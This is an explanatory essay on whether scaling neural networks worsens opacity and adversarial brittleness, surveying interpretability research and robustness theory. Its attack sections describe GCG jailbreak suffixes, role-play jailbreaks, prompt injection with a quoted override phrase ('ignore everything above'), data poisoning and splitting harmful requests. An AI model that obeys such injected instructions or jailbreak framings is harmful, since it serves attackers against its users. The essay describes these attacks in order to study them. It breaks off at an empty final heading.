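# Do neural networks become harder to understand and easier to attack as they grow?

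## What grows with a model, and how opacity and brittleness are measured

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer, through a long series of additions and multiplications. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, and they are set by training rather than written by a programmer. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in this way to predict the next fragment of a text. Most are then trained further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

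People have long had two complaints about neural networks. One is opacity, the difficulty of finding out how a model produces its outputs. Someone can print out all of a model's parameters and still be unable to say why it labelled a picture "cat". The other is adversarial brittleness, which means that a model does well on ordinary inputs but fails on inputs chosen by an adversary. The opposite of brittleness is robustness. Models have grown enormously, and researchers disagree about whether growth makes either problem worse. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier work on robustness had produced conflicting results. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount of it comes from differences in what researchers measure.

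### Four kinds of scale

"Bigger" can mean that a model has more parameters, that it learned from more training data, which researchers count in tokens (words or pieces of words), or that it used more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. It can also mean that a trained model uses more compute on each answer, typically by writing a longer chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. Using more compute on an answer doesn't change the model itself. For instance, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two OpenAI models while varying how long each one reasoned, without retraining either.

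One model can have fewer parameters than another but more training data, so which is bigger depends on the kind of scale being compared. Howe and colleagues attacked two families of language models that illustrate this. The ten Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them learned from the same collection of roughly 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models start at half a billion parameters, but their developer had 18 trillion tokens to train them on. The smallest Qwen2.5 model therefore has a twenty-fourth of the parameters of the largest Pythia model and sixty times its data.

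*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running a language model forward over text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter during training, takes about twice as many. As a rule of thumb, training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the training compute on the same data, and a hundred times if the data also grows tenfold.

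Capability is how well a model performs tasks. It is distinct from scale and usually rises with it, though not evenly. When Howe and colleagues gave Pythia models extra training to detect spam, the lowest accuracy they recorded was 98.0% for the smallest model and 99.0% for the largest, which had about 1,500 times as many parameters. On judging which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, the smallest and largest models tied at 60.9%. A finding that "larger models are easier to fool" could therefore reflect differences in parameters, data or capability, and identifying which requires holding the other two constant.

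### Looking inside a network

The parameters connect layers of neurons. A neuron adds up numbers from the layer before, each multiplied by a parameter, and passes on a single number, its activation. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, reading a network would be tedious but straightforward. Researchers looked for such neurons and found single neurons that respond to several kinds of thing at once, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars.

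Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a text being in French or mentioning a bridge. The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, which is a pattern across many neurons that gets stronger as the property is more present. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. This is a popular explanation for the cat-and-car neurons. However, Sharkey and colleagues warn that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature, which makes features hard to count.

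To test for a property they already have in mind, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the property is present. If the probe does well, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. Ablation is a more direct test of use, in which the researcher switches off a component and looks at what the model can no longer do.

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a model's activations without a list of properties drawn up beforehand. It is a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activations from those features alone. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and feature activity, so it learns to describe each piece of text with few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders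 on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had a dictionary of about 34 million features, and in all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

Researchers study features to learn what a model represents, and circuits to learn how it gets from those representations to an answer. A circuit is the set of components in a network that together carry out one behaviour. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) treat a language model as a web of connections between its main blocks. For each connection, they estimate how much the output would change if it carried corrupted information instead of the original information. They then form a candidate circuit by keeping the connections with the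 largest estimated effects intact and letting the rest carry corrupted information.

### Three measures of opacity

One way to compare how opaque models are is to describe what activates a single neuron or dictionary entry and check how well the description fits. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the fit from 0 (the description has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text that activated the entry). But a description can score well even when it is far too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic method gave a high score to the explanation that it fires on every "stop". Gao and colleagues think this danger grows as dictionaries get larger and their entries more specific.

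The complaint may instead be about the effort of explaining the whole model, however readable each part is. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, and within the GPT-4 family they needed larger dictionaries for larger models to reach the same error. Wu and Barez's connection counts show roughly how much there is to explain in small models: 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B, which has about ten times as many parameters. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. They add that it is unclear whether the relative resources required grow faster or slower than the model.

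A third measure is the share of behaviour explained. Researchers keep only the part of the model that the explanation covers, remove or scramble the rest, and measure how much of the original performance remains. Wu and Barez found that circuits with 1.3% of a model's connections recovered, on average, about 60% of its performance on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

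The share depends heavily on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 98.2% of performance compared with blanking those activations out. But blanking them out damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. They also estimated that training a model as good as GPT-4 with the reconstruction would take only 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Wu and Barez found a similar problem with circuits. One circuit for a marketing question scored 2.15 on the usual measure, where 1 means a perfect match, because it outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. On their own measure, which also counts overshooting as an error, it scored 0.

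These three measures need not move together, so two researchers could accurately report different answers about whether a larger model is harder to understand. If a model were ten times larger and had ten times as many features, each exactly as readable as before, the readability of a unit would not change, but explaining the whole model would take roughly ten times the effort. A researcher who could only build a dictionary of the old size would probably explain a smaller share of the model's behaviour.

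When a model reasons in writing, an observer can read its chain of thought instead of examining its neurons. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect the model's behaviour from that chain of thought. It could improve or worsen even if the neurons stay just as hard to interpret.

### Attacks, and what counts as a success

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that someone designs to make a machine learning system go wrong. In the standard case, the attacker starts from a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small fixed amount, often written ε. A common limit is 4 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use a process like training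 in reverse, repeatedly working out which way to shift each pixel to make the output more wrong and shifting it slightly.

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with an adversary instead of on many ordinary pictures because random tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but someone looking for it may well find it. They also point out that classifiers with better-than-human accuracy on ordinary images can often drop to random guessing under attack, so we can't infer robustness from capability alone.

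Even for images, robustness can be measured in more than one way, and the measures can rank classifiers differently. A researcher can fix ε and measure the model's worst-case performance under changes up to that size, or find the smallest change that fools the model on each image and average those sizes. Suppose tiny changes fool one classifier on half its images but only huge changes fool it on the rest, while moderate changes fool another classifier on every image. The second classifier looks perfectly robust when ε is small, but the first may well have the higher average.

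Language models face their own kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are written in plain language, such as a request to play a character who has no rules. Others are found by a search algorithm. The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them, using the model's gradients as a guide, until the reply is likely to open with something like "Sure, here is". In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, and the model follows them. For example, Zaremba and colleagues gave a model a question and a web page that contained the answer, after planting instructions on the page to output the word "COMPROMISED". In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns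 a behaviour the attacker wants.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers so that it learns to resist such attacks. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of the model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of the pool and ordinary data. The defender has to know roughly what the attacks will look like, and Zaremba and colleagues compare the result for language models to a game of whack-a-mole.

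Studies measure both attacks and defences by attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks, or of attacked inputs, on which the model fails. Howe and colleagues count only items that the model got right before the attack, because otherwise a weak model's ordinary mistakes would count as brittleness. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that jailbreak studies usually count the share of harmful requests that an attacker got answered, but differ in how many tries each request gets. They criticise a published comparison in which a new attack reached 89% against a Llama 2 model and GCG reached 31%, because the new attack had 392 tries at each request and GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. They also sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to a smaller Llama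 2 model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

Another model usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks on two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's errors lean towards false alarms on one system and misses on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Larger models may well write longer or more polished answers, and a judge that misreads those at a different rate could produce a trend with size where none exists.

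### The price of an attack

Even if everyone agrees on the success rate, it doesn't measure how hard the attacker had to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues observe that if a study allows ten attempts, a model broken on the first attempt and one broken on the tenth both score 100%.

In this example, a model with 1 billion parameters and another with 10 billion both fail after exactly 100 steps of the same attack, and each step runs 100 tokens forward and backward through the model. (Real GCG steps take more compute because they try many candidate swaps, but this doesn't change the comparison between the two models.) The earlier rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives the compute figures. The larger model appears twice below, once with the same amount of training data as the smaller model and once with ten times as much.

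| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion, same data | 10 billion, ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack computation (operations) | 6 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 3 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Attack as a share of training | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 300 million |

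Attacking the larger model takes the same number of steps but ten times as much computation. As a fraction of training compute, the attack is the same size as before if the data stayed fixed, and a tenth of that size if the data grew along with the model. The number of parameters multiplies both the attack compute and the training compute, so it cancels in the last row, leaving the number of tokens the attack processes divided by the number in the training data.

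None of these measures of an attacker's effort is right for every purpose. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on rented hardware pays for computation, so the tenfold rise is a real expense. An attacker who works through a company's chat window cares more about the number of steps, since every attempt risks a blocked account. The share of training compute is arguably a measure for developers, who can use it to check whether protection keeps pace with what they spend on a larger model. Howe and colleagues report all three measures, and their Pythia models, which use one dataset for every size, belong in the middle column. An attacker can also work out the prompt on a small open model and send the finished text to a large one, in which case the size of the target hardly affects the effort required.

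## The case that both problems get worse with size

Many researchers expect larger models to be harder to understand and to defend. They mostly base the first expectation on how complicated systems behave in general, and the second on what happened when the field moved from image classifiers to chatbots. They rarely start from measurements of models of different sizes.

### Why a larger model might be harder to explain

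Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, such as features and circuits. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that it probably won't work for advanced AI models because these are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect each other through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think greater complexity makes models both more powerful and more opaque.

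Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that large models are too complex for a short explanation to capture. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it over a billion times smaller. If a paragraph really captured what the model does, they reason, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation could still cover the usual cases, but it would leave out the exceptions. A lot of a model's complexity goes into handling those exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that this is often where the risks are. The omissions also matter for brittleness, because attackers look for unusual inputs that a short explanation wouldn't cover.

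The length argument is persuasive if the goal is a complete explanation of a large model, but it applies to small models too. A model a thousandth of the size still fills gigabytes, and a paragraph can't capture that either. People may also need much less than a complete explanation. A chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its moves. Hendrycks and Hiscott largely accept this. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which they think is often enough to predict what a model will do. So a model could become more opaque in their sense, because nobody can build an explanation from its smallest parts, while its overall behaviour stays fairly predictable.

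They also cite a long run of disappointing results, one of which involves a large model. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, did one kind of task. They found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved, but these neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved too. Showing that size was the problem would require putting the same effort into a smaller model and getting further. Some of the other failures happened in small models, which suggests that interpretability is hard at any size. In 2021, researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, but on a different dataset the neuron responded to other kinds.

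### Counting the possible links

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about mechanistic interpretability but share the worry about size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that as models scale "this gap risks widening". One reason is that the relevant computation may spread across many components. Another is the amount of computing that interpretability methods require. Researchers sometimes trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that work across several layers. Training them for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours on graphics processors, and Barez and colleagues consider this intractable for the largest models today. Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, they regard such difficulties as open challenges rather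 than fundamental barriers.

Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, states what many people in the field assume. As a model gets deeper and wider, its components can combine in more ways, each output may depend on more of them, and superposition may become more severe. Singh presents the point about superposition as a hypothesis. It also depends on features multiplying faster than dimensions, since a larger model usually has more of both.

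The growth in possible combinations is easier to put numbers on. Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information from one token to another. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its result to a running total that later layers read, so a head can influence any head in any later layer. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of layers. If every layer has H heads, each pair of layers has H × H possible links between heads, which gives a total of:

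H² × L(L − 1)/2

Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, according to *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), so it has 144 × 66 = 9,504 possible links. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it has 1,024 × 496 = 507,904. The larger model has about 43 times as many parameters and 7 times as many heads, but 53 times as many possible links, because the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of heads.

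A circuit uses only some of these links, and Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that any subnetwork of the model could be the circuit a researcher is looking for. If each link is either in the circuit or out of it, the number of possible circuits has about 2,900 digits for Pythia-160M and about 153,000 for Pythia-6.9B. Nobody tests them all; one automatic method instead starts with the whole network and goes through the links in turn, deleting each one the model can do without. Anwar and colleagues think that even this shortcut may be impractical for extremely large models. The method can also miss backup components, which only start working when the main ones are off.

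Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain several small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Picking two of eight experts allows 28 possible pairs in each of these layers, while picking two of 256 allows 32,640. Barez and colleagues note that the large number of possible routes makes circuits harder to find.

However, a model need not use all its possible connections. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B extra training that penalised attention connections between tokens while keeping their prediction error close to its original level. Afterwards, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of these connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%.

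This is good evidence that a fairly large model can do without most of its connections, but an ordinary model may use them anyway. Draye and colleagues blame training, which doesn't reward simple methods. (The connections they counted are between tokens, unlike the links between heads in the formula.) The few measurements of ordinary models are mixed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that a small set of heads handles grammatical number in Pythia models, while *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that larger Pythia models use more heads for the same task. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how tangled the heads could be, and they may be much less tangled than that.

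### Why a general-purpose model might be harder to defend

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most pessimistic case about brittleness in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They observe that a decade of research has failed to protect image classifiers even against tiny changes to pixels. They argue that "the situation is now even worse" with language models, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

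An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small enough change to the pixels leads to the wrong label. Success is harder to define for a chatbot, because it usually means a harmful answer, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Non-experts have trouble judging whether bomb-making instructions would produce a working bomb. It's also unclear which attacks should count. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the answer contains dangerous text but the user has learned nothing. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may write. A limit on pixel changes makes sense because a big enough change would turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, making "dog" the right answer, whereas bomb-making instructions are unacceptable whatever the prompt was.

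The problems are harder to solve partly because text comes in separate tokens. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and see whether the error grows, but can't change a word by a small amount. Automatic attacks on language models are therefore inefficient, and people still find better attacks by hand. This makes defense harder too, because adversarial training works best when the defender can generate strong attacks automatically, and most prompt injections are handwritten instructions such as "ignore everything above and do this first".

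Evaluation is harder in part because a filter that blocks harmful answers may resemble the model that judges whether attacks succeeded. The filter will then block nearly everything the judge would have counted, so the measured attack success rate will fall almost to zero, even if both miss the same dangerous answers. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, so evaluators have to check that the model is still useful across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also often update their models without saying so, which makes it hard for anyone else to repeat a test.

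Very little of this depends on the model's size. Size matters mainly because it makes models harder to study, which doesn't necessarily make them easier to attack. Rando and colleagues note that a single training run can cost millions of dollars, so researchers can't train a leading model with and without poisoned data and compare the results. They also discuss models that are supposed to stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. Testing such a model means considering changes to the parameters as well as to the input, and there are often a thousand times as many parameters as input values.

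Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, but they distinguish the average attack from the worst one, which a determined attacker may still find. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes their position hard to test, because no experiment can show that every possible attack on a chatbot would fail. They also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whereas an image classifier must still output "cat" when there is a cat. They reply that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions.

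### New abilities as ways in

Another, simpler argument is that an attacker can try to use whatever a model learns to do. Neither Rando and colleagues nor Anwar and colleagues state this as a general rule, but the attacks they describe are fairly good evidence for it.

Following instructions is the clearest example. A spam filter that reads an email saying "forward this to everyone" can at worst put the email in the wrong folder, but a chatbot might obey the instruction. Anwar and colleagues explain that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as a single stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Tools make such attacks, known as prompt injection, more serious, because a model with access to email may send messages on the attacker's behalf.

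New kinds of input also give attackers more ways to attack a model. Long prompts can weaken its safeguards, according to Rando and colleagues. If a model can read images, an attacker can write a jailbreak inside one or alter its pixels, as in attacks on image classifiers. Anwar and colleagues see no clear reason why chatbots that read images should be more robust than those classifiers, which researchers have failed to fix.

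Developers add tools and image reading deliberately, but some abilities come with more parameters and training data. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the original training, so a model sometimes complies with a harmful request written in a rare language or a code. A model that can't read the code is immune to this attack. Larger models can probably read more languages and codes, so size matters more directly here than in the rest of the case. But a more capable model might also be better at recognising a trick, so being open to more kinds of attack need not mean that more attacks succeed.

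### What each claim predicts

The claims about opacity are mostly about size, and the claims about brittleness are mostly about generality, the range of things a model can do. They predict different results:

| Claim | What has to grow | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Complex systems resist explanation part by part | Parameters | An explanation of a given length covers a smaller share of a larger model's behaviour |
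| Computation spreads out | Heads and layers | The circuit for the same task has more components in a larger model |
| Superposition gets worse | Features, faster than dimensions | A single neuron in a larger model responds to more unrelated things |
| Safety is hard to define and evaluate | Range of tasks | A small chatbot is about as hard to test as a large one, and a large image classifier is no harder than a small one |
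| Research becomes too expensive | Parameters and training compute | Researchers run fewer decisive tests on the largest models |
| New abilities are ways in | Number of abilities | Attacks succeed more often when a model gains an ability, but not when it only gains parameters |

Developers usually increase size and generality together, which makes these predictions easy to confuse. GPT-2 could only continue text, while current models are far larger and can also read images, browse the web and run programs. If attackers find more ways to make a current model misbehave, either its size or its generality could be responsible. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing models that differ only in number of parameters, or by attacking the same model with and without access to the web.

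## The case that larger models are clearer and harder to fool

Other researchers expect larger networks to be easier to understand and harder to fool. Their evidence for the first claim is mostly what a few people saw when they looked inside image classifiers. For the second, they cite a theorem that sets a minimum size for a network that memorises noisy data and still responds smoothly to small changes in its input.

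### Confused concepts and crisp ones

Around 2017, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah drew a curve for a talk, showing that he expected models to become less readable as they got stronger, then more readable, then less readable again. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), published the curve and explained the reasoning behind it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

It starts high because the simplest models are easy to read. A linear regression model multiplies each input by one number and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much an extra year of age adds to a prediction of blood pressure. Somewhat stronger models are much messier. Olah theorized that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. For example, a weak image classifier that can't represent a dog's ear might combine brown patches, a few curves and some grass.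 This combination could work fairly often without matching anything people have a word for.

Olah expected readability to rise again in stronger classifiers because they can represent the ear itself. He gave the example of InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. However, InceptionV1 has far fewer parameters, so the example supports a link between readability and capability, not size.

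Olah thought the rise in readability would continue until models reached roughly human-level performance. After that, he expected their concepts to remain crisp but become increasingly alien. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than people, Olah speculated that it has abstractions human players lack and hoped that people could learn them with effort. Hubinger suspects that the final drop in readability only reflects the limits of an unaided human reader. He thinks that if AI systems helped the reader, readability might level off or keep rising.

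Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post, objected that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People's own concepts are familiar to them, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from a brain's wiring. Filan also pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from the moves of strong programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. His objection is a serious problem for the curve as an account of opacity, because opacity depends on what researchers can recover as well as on how tidy a model's concepts are.

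### Do language models follow the curve?

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve holds for language. In an exchange published in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he said that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but tiny transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) are fairly easy. A one-layer transformer is easier to interpret than a large one.

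The other person replied that the curve could still be right, because one-layer transformers might be on the easy stretch at the start and current large models in the valley. But a curve that falls, rises and falls again can fit almost any pair of models unless someone says in advance where each belongs on it, and nobody in the exchange had a way to do that.

Olah said in the discussion that people "shouldn't take this graph too seriously". He had meant it as a vague intuition even in 2017. He still thought that some models get harder to understand and then easier as they get stronger. In his examples, a model that classifies handwritten digits with no hidden layer (no neurons between input and output) is easy to understand, and adding one hidden layer makes it very hard. Large convolutional networks, which scan an image for small patterns, are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably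 easier again, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah described these observations as neither rigorous nor systematic. In a later experiment on vision models, scale alone didn't make them easier to interpret.

He also offered several rival explanations for the trend:

- The data may matter more than the model. A network that overfits memorises quirks of its training examples, which may make its features less readable. AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from a harder dataset than the digit classifiers, so they may have overfitted less.
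- The later models may have less superposition.
- Overfitting may cause superposition. A memorised feature responds only to a few specific cases, and features that are rarely active can share neurons without often interfering.
- The trend may be a quirk of vision models, or just of the ones Olah happened to study.

Olah suspected a mixture, but he thought superposition was the main influence in language models because their features tend to be active less often than those of vision models.

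If weak models are confusing because they lack capacity, adding parameters should make them clearer, but if the cause is overfitting, adding parameters without adding data could make them more confusing. There is some evidence that larger language models have less interference. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that, in the output layers of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the vectors for different tokens overlap less in wider models. But this doesn't show that a person could interpret the model's other features, and a larger model may have many more of them.

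One commenter suggested that Nanda and Olah could both be right. People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it doesn't do much. As models grow, people might be able to explain more behaviour in total but a smaller share of it.

### Can interpretability catch up?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is optimistic for a different reason. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he accepts that bigger models are more complicated but argues that interpretability methods are improving fast enough to catch up. He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

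His main evidence is how quickly researchers overcame superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to extract over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and have since begun to trace circuits. For instance, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

Amodei also describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but finding one planted flaw is much easier than showing that a model has no flaws. Judging by Amodei's own estimates, the field also had far to go. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, and he expects there are millions.

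Even so, he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed for it to detect most model problems by 2027. He also hopes it will help with brittleness, since developers who could look inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time. He worries that extremely capable models could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the tools are ready.

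None of this implies that larger models are easier to understand. If Amodei is right, a large model in 2030 could be less opaque than a small one was in 2020, but at any given date the larger of two models could still be harder to interpret.

### Why fitting noise smoothly takes size

The argument about brittleness is more precise. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a network needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a network's output per unit change in its input. Suppose a network outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, with zero as the dividing line. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, an attacker has to move a cat picture by a distance of at least 1 to reach the line. If the constant is 10, moving it by 0.1 might be enough.

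The network has p parameters and learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels. Some of the labels are partly random, as when a digit is so smudged that people disagree about it. A network fits below the noise level if its training error is lower than the true pattern alone would allow, which means that it has memorised some of the randomness. Bubeck and Sellke proved that any such network very probably has

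Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(nd/p)

if we leave out constants, logarithms and a factor for how far below the noise it gets.

They assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all of the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, for example, have this property.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. It starts with one function with Lipschitz constant L and examples randomly labeled +1 or −1. Because of isoperimetry, the function can't output +1 on a large part of the data and −1 on another large part, so at least one of the two outputs has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²), where exp(x) is e to the power x. The chance that the function matches all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p)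 noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

### The numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. For a network with 1 million parameters, the bound is √(60,000 × 784 / 1,000,000), or about 7. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about 47 million parameters, or 784 per image.

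The 7 shows how the bound scales and isn't a guarantee. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which multiplies the square root by at most 1/512 for standard idealised data. The proven minimum for this network is therefore below 0.014, though Peter doesn't claim the constants are the best possible.

The dimension of 784 is also too high, because real digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and consider values between 15 and 150. Multiplying these values by the 60,000 images gives 900,000 to 9 million parameters, in line with their own estimate of 1 million to 10 million. For the network with 1 million parameters, the bound falls from 7 to between 1 and 3.

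Bubeck and Sellke compare this estimate with an earlier experiment in which Madry and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to resist attacks on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. They call the comparison highly speculative, but consider their law far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per example. That seems generous, because although 3 million is inside their range, the big jump came at about 3 times the classical prediction of 60,000 and less than a quarter of their figure of 900,000.

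Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network for ImageNet, a set of about 14 million photographs, needs at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had only 100 million to 1 billion at the time, so perhaps they were too small. But the estimate assumes that the data has an effective dimension in the thousands. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a study that put it at about 40. In that case a robust network would need only 560 million parameters, and networks of that size already existed.

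### Necessary but not sufficient

The theorem limits what small networks can do, but it doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke show that about n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit to exist. Their construction puts a small bump of the right height at each training example and keeps the function flat elsewhere. But a large network can also represent many jagged functions, and training may produce one of those instead.

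*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) shows that larger models are not always more robust. In random-features models, training adjusts only the second layer of a two-layer network. With many common activation functions, these models become more sensitive to small input changes as the dataset grows, however many neurons they have. A million times as much data makes the minimum sensitivity ten times higher. The neural tangent kernel, another simplified model of a two-layer network, can be robust as soon as it has enough parameters to satisfy the law, so two models with the same number of parameters can differ in robustness.

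Real networks can become less smooth at first as they grow. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained image classifiers of increasing width on data with up to 20% random labels and measured how steeply each one's output changed around its training images. The steepness rose until the network was just big enough to classify every training image correctly, then fell as the network grew further. This suggests that larger networks are smoother only past a certain size, which depends on the data. Gamba and colleagues measured typical steepness and didn't attack the networks, but Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, found that larger image networks resist attacks better.

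Smoothness on the training data isn't enough for robustness on new data either. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently smooth model whose training error is below the noise level must have a higher error under attack on new examples than on its training examples, because it has memorised the noise in the training labels and can't predict the noise in new ones.

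A network that doesn't memorise noise may not need the extra size. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply if a developer stops training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which stopping early worked.

### What changes with weaker assumptions

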